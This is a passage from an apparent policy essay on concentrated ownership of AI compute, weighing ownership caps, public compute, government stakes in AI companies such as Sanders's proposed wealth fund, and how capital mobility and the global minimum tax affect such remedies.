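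Partnerships are harder to classify. The OECD notes that partnerships with AI developers give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others can't get, and that exclusive agreements may justify intervention. A cloud company with a large minority stake in an AI developer and an exclusive chip contract could have considerable influence over the developer without formal control. The regulator would have to decide when the two companies count as one owner, and companies would design their contracts to stay just below the threshold.

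### Forcing a sale

A 10% ceiling on each owner's share of compute would have affected several companies at the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents and could have kept at most 10 million between them. Other owners would have had to take at least 4 million, reducing the hyperscalers' share from 71% to 50% or less.

Google's excess of 3 million chips would have cost about $120 billion new, at the $40,000 per chip used earlier. Google would get much less for used chips, particularly if other companies had to sell at the same time. Buyers of its TPUs would probably also need Google's software and engineers, leaving them dependent on the company the ceiling was meant to weaken. Selling whole data centers with their staff would reduce this problem.

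A regulator could avoid most forced sales by phasing in a cap on each owner's share while total compute is growing quickly. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, even an owner with half of the world's compute could fall below 10% in two years by adding none. At 10% annual growth, this would take about 17 years.

### Spectrum, bank deposits and land

In 1994 the FCC limited each mobile phone company to 45 megahertz of the roughly 180 then available for mobile service in an area, which left room for at least four companies. The limit was hard to evade because the FCC issued the licenses. But companies wanted more frequencies for new services, and in 2001 the FCC voted to raise the limit and then abolish it at the start of 2003. The country then had six national carriers. Mergers reduced them to four by 2005 and three in 2020. Some of those mergers might have happened anyway, so this is only suggestive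 evidence that the limit had been protecting competition.

Another 1994 law, the Riegle-Neal Act, generally prevents a bank from taking over a bank in another state if the merged bank would hold more than 10% of US deposits. It doesn't stop a bank from growing by attracting customers. It also has an exception for failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan Chase to buy First Republic in 2023 although it already held more than 10%. Ramzanali reports that the three largest US commercial banks have 35% of the industry's assets, about half the market share of the three largest cloud companies. The law may partly explain why banking is less concentrated. A similar rule for compute would have done little to limit Google's share, because Google got its quarter by designing and buying chips instead of taking over rivals.

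Indian states began setting ceilings on landholdings in the 1950s. Many landowners kept their estates by registering plots in the names of relatives, servants or people who didn't exist, and the states redistributed only about 2% of the country's farmland. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found in 2000 that reforms giving tenants better terms had reduced poverty, while the ceilings had no clear effect. For compute, the equivalent of those tenancy reforms would be rules that protect companies renting chips, such as Ramzanali's ban on favoring certain customers. Such rules might achieve more than a ceiling that owners can easily evade.

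Japan's land reform went much further. Under the American occupation after 1945, the government bought most of the land that landlords rented out and sold it to the tenants. Tenants worked 46% of farmland before the reform and about 10% by 1950. Village committees that included tenants knew who really owned each field, and the landlords had little influence over an occupying army.

A government would have a better chance of enforcing a ceiling if it acted now, before the owners of compute gained much influence over it. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly warns that waiting too long could entrench the largest technology companies.

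### Lost economies of scale

Dividing compute among more owners could make AI more expensive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that the research organization RAND sees features of a natural monopoly in the market for foundation models, the large general models that other AI products build on. In a natural monopoly, one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. If a model costs $10 billion to train, five companies each training their own would spend $50 billion in total.

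That argument is weaker against having many chip owners than against having many developers. Running twice as many chips takes roughly twice the hardware and electricity, so an owner with 2 million chips could probably run each one about as cheaply as an owner with 5 million.

A ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents would also leave plenty of compute for research. The training run described earlier, on 30,000 H100s, would use 1.5% of it. DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Google could have complied by taking chips from its cloud customers and advertising business, without taking any from DeepMind.

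Barnett examined how much hardware it took to develop 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than 8 H100s. The hardware needed grew about 2.1-fold a year, and at that rate the median innovation in 2028 would take only about 1,000 H100s. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and whatever the leading companies kept secret, so real needs are higher, but they would have to be about 2,000 times higher to reach the ceiling.

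The drawbacks of a limit could grow once AI does the research. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory's progress is then proportional to its compute, so a cut from 5 million H100-equivalents to 2 million would slow progress by 60%. Some people would welcome the slowdown, but it would also delay useful discoveries.

### Algorithms that outrun the limit

A ceiling limits how many chips an owner may hold, but better algorithms get more work out of each chip. How much this matters depends on whether the ceiling is meant to limit an owner's power relative to rivals or to keep every owner's power below a dangerous level. Sastry and colleagues make a similar distinction for regulating AI models. If an improvement reaches every owner, each owner's share of the work stays the same, so a cap on the share of chips one owner may hold still limits relative power.

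A ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents would do very little to keep every owner below a dangerous level. By the earlier estimate, replacing a million office staff would take about 70,000 H100-equivalents, so an owner at the ceiling would have nearly 30 times as much as needed. A ceiling low enough to prevent any one owner from replacing that many staff would be about a third of 1% of the world's compute. The world's compute would then have to be split among nearly 300 owners, and regulators would have to lower the ceiling whenever algorithms improved.

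Secret algorithms weaken even the relative limit. A developer whose private methods were twice as efficient as everyone else's could do about 18% of the world's AI work with 10% of the chips, and no registry would reveal it. Barnett expects tight limits on compute to encourage research into methods that need less of it, so owners at the limit might look especially hard for them.

### The regulator's own power

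The agency that keeps the registry and orders sales would itself become powerful. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may capture such an agency, and that governments could use control of compute to suppress dissent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that remote controls built into chips would concentrate power in the few states that produce them, above all the US.

The danger depends on which tools the agency has. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working unless a regulator renewed their license. A president who controlled that switch could disable an opponent's data centers overnight. Enforcing a ceiling doesn't require such a switch, because owning too many chips is rarely an emergency. The agency could count chips once a year and ask a court to order the sale of any excess.

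The agency could also leave small owners alone. At most 99 owners can each hold more than 1% of the world's compute, so the agency could investigate only a short list of owners in detail and use factory records to look for owners who had split up their holdings. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale compute, providing for judicial review, and protecting whistleblowers.

The power to grant exceptions may be more dangerous than the registry. A president who could exempt a company from the ceiling could offer its owners something very valuable. Ramzanali's plan limits such discretion by requiring companies to separate even if no agency acts. A ceiling would also have to cover the government's holdings, or the state could become the only owner without a limit.

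Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that control over computation was fairly widely distributed, and worried that regulation would centralize it. This objection is weaker for AI chips because five companies already own most of them. A regulator that could only count chips and go to court would probably have less power than any of those companies.

### Agreements between companies

Companies could agree to hold less compute, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to buy fewer chips could look like an agreement to raise prices. If the largest owners kept chips scarce, they could keep collecting the 94 cents an hour of rent that competition from new data centers would otherwise eliminate.

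Even talking publicly about restraint has led to a lawsuit. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The lawsuit doesn't show that the companies broke the law, but it gives them a reason to be cautious.

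Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If Congress enacted a ceiling on compute, it would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

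In November 2026, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI ability rather than on compute ownership, according to The Next Web. AI laboratories would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even with a perfect measure, the proposal would not limit compute ownership, since a company could keep its model below the limit and run it on half the world's chips.

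## Sharing out compute or ownership of AI companies

If Google had to sell 3 million chips to get under a ceiling, the most likely buyers would be other large companies. Several proposals would instead give everyone a share of the compute, of the companies that own it, or of the income from it. Trammell and Ho argue that these proposals differ mainly in how much control people get over capital. The table follows their ranking, from least control to most.

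| Scheme | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of capital | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or public services, paid for by the fund's returns | The state they elect also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | They vote their own shares and collect the dividends directly |
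| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines of their own | They can redirect the machines, turn them off or even destroy them |

The ranking is only approximate. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic government voting a large block of shares might influence a company more than millions of separate shareholders would.

Kill switches would let people stop machines as workers now stop work. Proponents admit that the switches may sound cartoonish, and warn of immense risks if a government fitted them badly to critical infrastructure. Before AI replaces human labor, a strike by a tenth of all workers would cost about 5.5% of national income. If the public owned half of all compute and a tenth of the public switched theirs off, 5% of all compute would stop.

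At the end of 2025 there was about one H100-equivalent for every 400 people in the world, so people would have to share switches and agree on when to use them. Thieves who stole enough switches could shut down a hospital. If companies kept adding chips without switches, the public's share of compute would shrink as fast as that of any owner who stops buying.

### Why not just send cash?

People who receive cash can decide whether to buy shares or fix the roof. Trammell and Ho note that anyone worried about losing the payments could spend them on bonds, voting shares or even a family farm. They give three reasons why a government might still hand out capital instead of cash.

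If people are left to invest on their own, they may save too little, because they are used to earning a living and to a state that looks after them. A single large fund can also invest at lower cost, buy into private companies that don't accept small investors, and cast everyone's votes together.

The reason most relevant to political power is that widespread ownership may protect people other than the owners. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect even those without guns. Suppose a billionaire offers you $400 for voting shares worth $320. You gain $80 by selling, but you bear only a tiny part of the harm that the billionaire's extra influence does to the whole country. If everyone reasons this way, the billionaire ends up with all the shares.

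This argument supports restricting sales as well as giving people shares, but the restriction would hurt someone who needed to sell their shares to avoid eviction. Basic income has a similar problem. Trammell and Ho suggest a government might limit borrowing against future payments, as American law already does for Social Security.

### A slice of GPT-7

In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested on the All-In podcast that the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research, TechSpot reported. Altman had earlier backed an experiment that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* includes a longer transcript, in which he said that giving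 people money would help with some problems but wouldn't solve all of them.

According to TechSpot, Altman never explained the idea further, so it is still unclear who would issue the slices, which is the most important question. If OpenAI issued them, they would be vouchers for its own service. OpenAI could refuse certain uses or change what a voucher bought, so people would have about as much control as any other customer. A government could instead buy chips and divide the computing time among people, or require every large owner to set aside some capacity for them. People would then also need a model to run, which would be easier to get if good open-weight models exist.

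An equal share of the world's AI compute would not be worth much at first. If everyone in the world had an equal share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and each chip ran 7,000 hours a year, each person would get 17.5 chip-hours a year, worth about $48 at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour. By Epoch AI's central estimate, that share would provide roughly 90 minutes a week of an AI worker's time, for tasks AI could do in 2025.

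A richer country could give its citizens more. If the US government bought 2 million H100-equivalents for $80 billion and divided their time among 340 million Americans, each would get about 41 hours a year, worth $113.

But chips lose value as they age. If the government never bought any more and rental prices fell by 30% a year, the $113 would shrink to $39 in three years. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold each year, the American public's share of it would drop from 10% to less than 1% over the same period. To stay at 10%, the government would need another 3 million H100-equivalents in the first year alone, which would cost $84 billion even at prices 30% lower. A slice of a particular model would lose value too, since few people would want GPT-7 once GPT-8 came out.

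A better design would promise everyone a fixed share of whatever capacity exists each year. This would need permanent funding, probably from the taxes discussed earlier. The advantage over cash is that if AI labor became very cheap, a share would sell for less but could still do as much work as before, or more with better algorithms.

### Who would buy the slices

Most people have no use for 41 hours on an AI chip, so they would sell that time. The highest bidders would probably be the companies that already use the most compute, and OpenAI would still be running the same models on the same chips. Universal basic compute would then amount to a basic income that rises and falls with the price of renting chips.

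Letting people sell their entitlement permanently would be worse. In 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, often to company managers and investment funds, and ownership soon became concentrated. A government could avoid this by letting people sell only the current year's hours, so that someone who sold all their hours in a bad year would still get new ones the next January.

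Annual resale also leaves people some leverage, because they could refuse to sell to a particular company. Refusing would matter only if many people did it together and the company couldn't easily get chips elsewhere, as in the 2026 shortage. A club that pooled a million people's hours could bargain much better than any member could alone, although whoever ran the club would have some of the power.

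### Publicly owned compute

A government can also keep the chips and give time on them to people with a good use for it. Britain gives researchers time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Its compute is roughly 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

A much larger public cluster would be affordable. 100,000 H100s would cost $4 billion at $40,000 each. They could handle about a dozen training runs a year, each large enough to train a model like most of 2026's Claude models. PYMNTS describes a proposal to pay for public compute with the returns on government stakes in AI companies.

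Public compute helps universities and small companies that couldn't afford to compete for chips, and the operator can forbid them to resell their computing time. But officials have to choose who gets it, which they wouldn't if everyone received an equal slice. A government that disliked a university could turn down its applications, so an independent panel should probably make the decisions, as one often does for research grants. A large public cluster would also give the government chips that it could use to replace officials who refused its orders with AI.

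### OpenAI's offer

Most of the political interest in 2026 was in sharing out AI companies rather than chips. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no investments. AI companies would donate shares to the fund.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of the company. That stake was worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Under the plan, other companies, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta, would make similar donations. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported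 that the shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

Nobody had settled what voting rights the shares would carry or whether Congress would have to approve the fund. The nonprofit foundation that owns 26% of OpenAI and legally controls the company might have to renegotiate that control. The newsletter Aroko, a weak source, relayed reports that Anthropic had held no such talks and preferred a "digital dividend" funded by taxes.

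Altman says the donation is meant to share the benefits of AI. Sebastian Mallaby suggests he may also want the government on his side, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. The donation could be a good deal for OpenAI's owners on those grounds alone. Removing a one-in-ten chance that Congress would take half of the company would save them about 5% of its value on average, which is as much as the donation costs.

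### Trump's partnership

President Trump has also shown interest in government stakes. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling reporters on June 5, in reference to the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that the stakes under discussion would be voluntary.

The administration has done similar deals in other industries. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* counts $10 billion that the federal government has committed in exchange for shares, most of it for Intel. But the White House had published no details of a plan for AI companies by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Trump ordered officials to plan a general sovereign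 wealth fund in February 2025, but Aroko reports that their plan had not won approval by May 2026.

### Sanders's 50% levy

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to require AI companies to hand over ten times as much as OpenAI offered. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centers, AI chips or advanced robots, so it covers owners of compute as well as model developers. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company.

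In the earlier example of a company with 100 shares, the founder holds 12 that carry ten votes each. The company would issue the Treasury 12 shares with ten votes each and 88 with one. The founder's part of the profits would fall from 12% to 6%, and the founder's votes from 58% to 29%. The Treasury would have exactly half the votes, enough to block a decision but not to pass one alone.

A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, so Google, for example, could not keep its data centers and its advertising business together. Afterward, whenever an AI company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

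The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could initially pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to such a fund (Fortune, 2026).

The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action after the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on June 18. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

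### What a household would get

The US has about 133 million households. The table divides several possible stakes equally among them, assuming each stake pays out 5% of its value a year, the rate in Sanders's bill.

| Stake | Total value | Value per household | Yearly payment per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $320 | $16 |
| 2% of a company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $451 | $23 |
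| 5% of every company in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $5,300 | $263 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $53,000 | $2,630 |

None of these would replace a wage. To pay every household the $60,000 that the bookkeeper in the earlier example earned, a fund with a 5% payout would need about $160 trillion, 23 times the size of Sanders's fund.

But these values come from an economy where people still do most of the work. If AI replaced most of them, AI companies might be worth many times more, and the payments would grow just when people needed them. A stake in AI companies would therefore partly insure people against losing work. The insurance is only partial because the profits from AI might go to landowners, or competition might erode them by lowering prices. AI shares would then pay little even though people had lost their jobs.

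A more immediate problem with Sanders's plan is finding the cash for payouts. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would receive only $70 billion. It could raise the rest by selling shares, but under the bill no payout may require a sale, and selling would reduce the public's votes. The fund's directors could instead press the companies to pay larger dividends. That would leave less money for new data centers, which might suit people who want AI to slow down but not those counting on the fund to grow.

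### Alaska and Norway

Sanders's precedents are the funds that Alaska and Norway built from oil revenue. Alaska's holds over $89 billion and pays residents a yearly dividend, while Norway's pays for public services.

Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. Politics explains part of this variation. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the payment depends on the legislature's annual budget. Withdrawing 5% of the fund's $89 billion would provide about $6,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, but legislators spend most of what they withdraw on public services.

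Americans would be in a similar position under Sanders's bill, because Congress would decide each year how to divide the money between direct payments and programs such as health care and housing. People would own the fund collectively, but no individual would have a right to a payment. If the government gave people their own shares, politicians would have to take them away to stop the dividends, which would probably be harder than cutting a budget.

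Norway has reduced its dependence on oil by investing its oil revenue abroad, in small stakes in thousands of companies. A fall in the oil price cuts the state's income but hurts the fund much less. The fund in Sanders's bill would hold only AI companies. If their shares fell by 60%, the payment of about $1,000 would drop to about $400, and families that relied on it would lose the difference. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses, which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

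The loss could also come during a recession, when tax revenue and wages would fall too. The Congressional Research Service warns that a slump in AI investment could cause one. Many people's retirement savings would fall as well, because eight technology companies with large AI businesses already make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

A fund could protect people better by gradually selling AI shares and buying shares in other companies, as Norway in effect did with its oil. It would receive part of the profits whichever companies earned them, but it would give up most of its votes in AI companies. Norway's fund is not allowed to hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company, so it receives income from many companies without controlling any of them.

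Cameron argues that technology companies are too different from the industries behind funds like Norway's for the comparison to hold. One difference is that Norway's oil was there whether or not investors trusted the government, while an AI company's value depends on investments it has yet to make.

### Would investment fall?

In principle, a one-time levy can't discourage investments that companies have already made. Sanders's levy also wouldn't discourage a company from spending its own profits on a new data center. Half of those profits would belong to the Treasury, so the company's private owners would pay half the cost and receive half the returns.

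The rule on new shares is more damaging. Suppose a company sells investors $10 billion of new shares to build a data center worth $15 billion. It must also give the Treasury $10 billion of shares for free. The company gains a $15 billion data center but issues $20 billion of shares, so the existing shareholders, who decide whether to build, lose $5 billion on a worthwhile project. A data center financed this way would have to be worth at least twice its cost for them to break even.

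This rule would favor companies that can pay for chips out of profits, such as the hyperscalers, over those that rely on investors. OpenAI grew rapidly largely on investors' money, and a new challenger would find that much harder to do under the rule. The rule could slow the growth of private rivals to the companies that already own the most compute. Exempting shares that a company sells for cash would solve most of this problem, but the Treasury's stake would then shrink as companies grew.

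New companies would face the levy as soon as they succeeded. If an investor puts $100 million into a start-up that has a 15% chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worthless, the expected value is $150 million. A 50% levy on success reduces that to $75 million, which is less than the investment, so the investor would not fund the start-up. Investors in older companies might also fear that Congress would repeat a levy it had described as one-time. Critics cited in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) expect companies to move abroad.

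OpenAI's plan would do far less harm than Sanders's levy, because the 5% donation is voluntary and would cost investors a tenth as much. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies or shareholders might challenge the levy as unconstitutional, and investors could face years of uncertainty while the courts decide.

### Owning what it regulates

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason not to regulate it strictly. Axios notes that if the government accepted OpenAI's offer, it would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have a reason to make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with other money.

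The government already has an interest in these companies' profits through the corporate income tax, whose official rate is 21%. Every profitable company owes the tax, so the government does about equally well whichever one wins. Another 5% is small by comparison, but if the government owned shares only in OpenAI, it would gain when OpenAI took customers from Anthropic, and it might award contracts or write safety rules to favor OpenAI. Equal stakes in every large AI company would reduce favoritism among them, but not favoritism toward the group as a whole. The American Action Forum warns that a government with such stakes would tend to protect established companies.

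With a stake as large as Sanders's, voters would have the same conflict. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the yearly dividend would give people a reason not to. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American's payment would fall by about $100 a year.

Universal Asset Owners, a site for investors, raises the opposite possibility, that public ownership might lead regulators to hold a company to a higher standard. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. Public ownership could make regulation stricter or softer, but softer regulation seems the greater risk, because a falling dividend is easier to notice than an accident that a safety rule prevented.

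PYMNTS describes one solution, a separate fund with limited voting rights and legal barriers between its managers and the regulators. This would make it harder for officials to misuse the stake. But it would also give up most of the control that a wealth fund provides and a basic income doesn't, so the founders would decide how the chips are used.

### Who votes the public's shares

Sanders does want the public to have control. "The people representing the public will say, sorry, you can't do that," he told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors at each company as it could. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this cost the other shareholders money.

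If the bill covered all the compute the hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025, the public's half would be about 7 million H100-equivalents, more than Google had. One commission would then have a veto over most of the world's AI compute and over several of the best models.

To limit political control, the bill allows no more than four commissioners from one party, lets the president remove commissioners only for serious failings, and requires the commission to publish its votes. But the president would choose all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would control every appointment and could fill the three seats closed to its members with sympathetic independents. A president who wanted obedient AI officials could then use the commission to press several developers to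 remove their models' refusals.

The American Action Forum also expects the commission's directors to coordinate rival companies, since the directors would all follow the same agenda. US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving on the boards of two competitors for this reason. The bill forbids coordination, but the forum asks how anyone would enforce the ban. Large index funds already own shares in most of these rivals, though they don't hold half the votes or fill half the board seats.

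Giving the votes to individuals would avoid creating a powerful commission, but many people wouldn't use them. Small shareholders in American companies typically vote about 30% of their shares. If the public held half the votes in the earlier company and used 30% of them, while all the private shareholders voted, the founder's 29% would become about 44% of the votes cast. The founder would then need only a few allies to win.

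People would have to do much less if they only had a right to block a few specific decisions. Trammell and Ho mention ownership structures in which minority shareholders can veto certain changes to company policy. For example, the law could let holders of a tenth of the public's shares stop a developer from retraining its model to help with an illegal seizure of power. The developer would have to announce such changes in advance, and someone outside the company would have to check that it wasn't making them in secret.

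## Whether one country can act alone

If one country taxes compute, caps what an owner may hold, or takes half of every AI company for the public, the owners can build their next data centers somewhere else. The country would then have less compute and less revenue, and ownership worldwide would be as concentrated as before. This objection is more serious when the remedy applies to things that can leave the country quickly.

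### What can leave, and how fast

A working data center is hard to move. Its owner could ship the chips to another country, but they would earn nothing until they were installed in a new building with a power supply. A government that taxes existing data centers can therefore expect several years of revenue before the chips wear out or become obsolete.

New chips can go wherever there is electricity. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all the earnings into the other country, that country has twice as much capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about one year. Compute in 2026 is closer to the faster case. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that hosts three quarters of it and gets no new chips will host 30% of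 it after one year and 12% after two.

A developer can move its profits abroad while its chips stay in the country. Suppose an American company sells $10 billion of AI services a year from data centers in Ohio, at a cost of $6 billion. If its subsidiary in a tax haven owns the model's weights and charges it $3.5 billion a year to use them, only $500 million of the $4 billion profit is taxable in the US. Tax authorities challenge such prices, but they have trouble proving what a unique model is worth. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, academic studies estimate that companies shift around 40% of multinational profits offshore.

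| What a government taxes or limits | How the owner could escape | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data centers | Stop replacing old chips | Several years |
| New data centers | Build in another country | One to three years |
| Profits | Move legal ownership of the model | Months |
| A company's legal home | Register a new company abroad, or merge with a foreign one | Immediate for a new company, harder for an old one |
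| Sales to local customers | Give up the customers | No easy escape |

Mobility also weakens the case for taxing rent. In the earlier example, an 80% tax on rent leaves the owner with $38 of the $50 an installation earns, which is enough to make it worth building. But the owner would keep $47 in a neighboring country that taxes rent at 20%, so a tax on rent can change where companies build data centers even when it doesn't stop them from building.

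### How American states compete

More than 30 US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Ramzanali counts these exemptions and local property tax cuts among the public subsidies behind the AI boom. Virginia's legislative auditors found that the state's exemption saved the industry about $928 million in fiscal 2023. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year. Texas raised its estimate of its exemption's cost for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in under two years.

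A 6% sales tax on a $40,000 chip is $2,400, or about four months' rent at the 2026 rate of $6,600 a year. Few owners would have abandoned a project over that. But they could avoid the tax by choosing another state, and Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's sales tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. If every state had kept its sales tax on chips, most of the data centers would probably still have been built, and the states would have collected the tax.

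Moving between countries is harder than moving between states. A company that leaves Virginia for Ohio keeps the same currency, courts and export rules, while one that leaves for the Gulf needs permission to export its chips and has to trust a foreign government not to seize them. So the state figures probably overstate how easily a national tax would drive data centers abroad. A federal tax would also end this competition, because it would be the same in every state.

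### The case for a worldwide tax

Trammell and Patel extend that reasoning to the whole world, calling a global and highly progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They expect capital to become more mobile as AI improves. With faster growth and depreciation, more of the world's capital is always new, and owners can still choose where to put new capital. A factory that needs no workers can be built in an uninhabited desert. Eventually some capital might operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax system.

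They also expect tax havens to become harder to punish. In 2010 the US threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland's economy is much smaller than America's. Today a haven's population limits its output, but an automated haven would not have this limit. If a haven with 1% of world output grew by 40% a year while everyone else grew by 10%, its output would match the rest of the world's in about 19 years.

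A government acting alone could tax land, which can't move abroad. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of global income, so a tax on them could raise at most that much. US taxes already come to about 25% of output. Rents on city land and on the land under data centers would raise the limit somewhat.

Albrecht replies that governments could also tax consumption. This would solve much of the revenue problem for a single country, since most people won't emigrate to avoid a consumption tax, but it would do little to limit owners' power.

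Mowshowitz thinks a planetary tax would be quite doable if the major powers wanted one, because they could restrict movements of capital and impose their will on weaker countries. He questions whether voters would still control the major powers once people had lost their economic and military value. He also thinks most threats by technology companies to leave California are bluffs, but that wealth taxes do drive people away. An American federal wealth tax would be harder to escape than a Californian one, because the US taxes its citizens wherever they live.

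### The global minimum tax

Governments have already adopted part of what Trammell and Patel want. Since 2024, a growing number of countries have applied a 15% minimum tax to the profits of multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million, under rules negotiated through the OECD.

Suppose a company books $1 billion of profit in Bermuda and pays 5% tax there. In the original design, the company owes another 10%, or $100 million, and Bermuda has the first right to collect it. If Bermuda doesn't, the country where the parent company is headquartered can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. Bermuda gains nothing by charging less than 15%, because the company pays the difference anyway.

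Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that more than 60 countries and territories apply the global minimum tax. The OECD estimates that it raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in the first year, or 2.4 to 3.4% of the world's corporate income tax. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD working paper, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. It found that the tax raised effective rates, and it found no significant loss of investment or jobs.

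Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, points out that the revenue was about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. Michel also thinks one year is too soon to look for lost investment. That is fair, especially since a company planning a data center in 2024 had probably chosen the site earlier. Michel calculates from other research that the tax will eventually reduce investment by about 8%.

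Tax havens have done well so far under the global minimum tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites newspaper reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large gains in revenue, and that Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the tax. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). This is good evidence that a small country can raise a very low tax rate without losing most of its companies if other countries have the same minimum.

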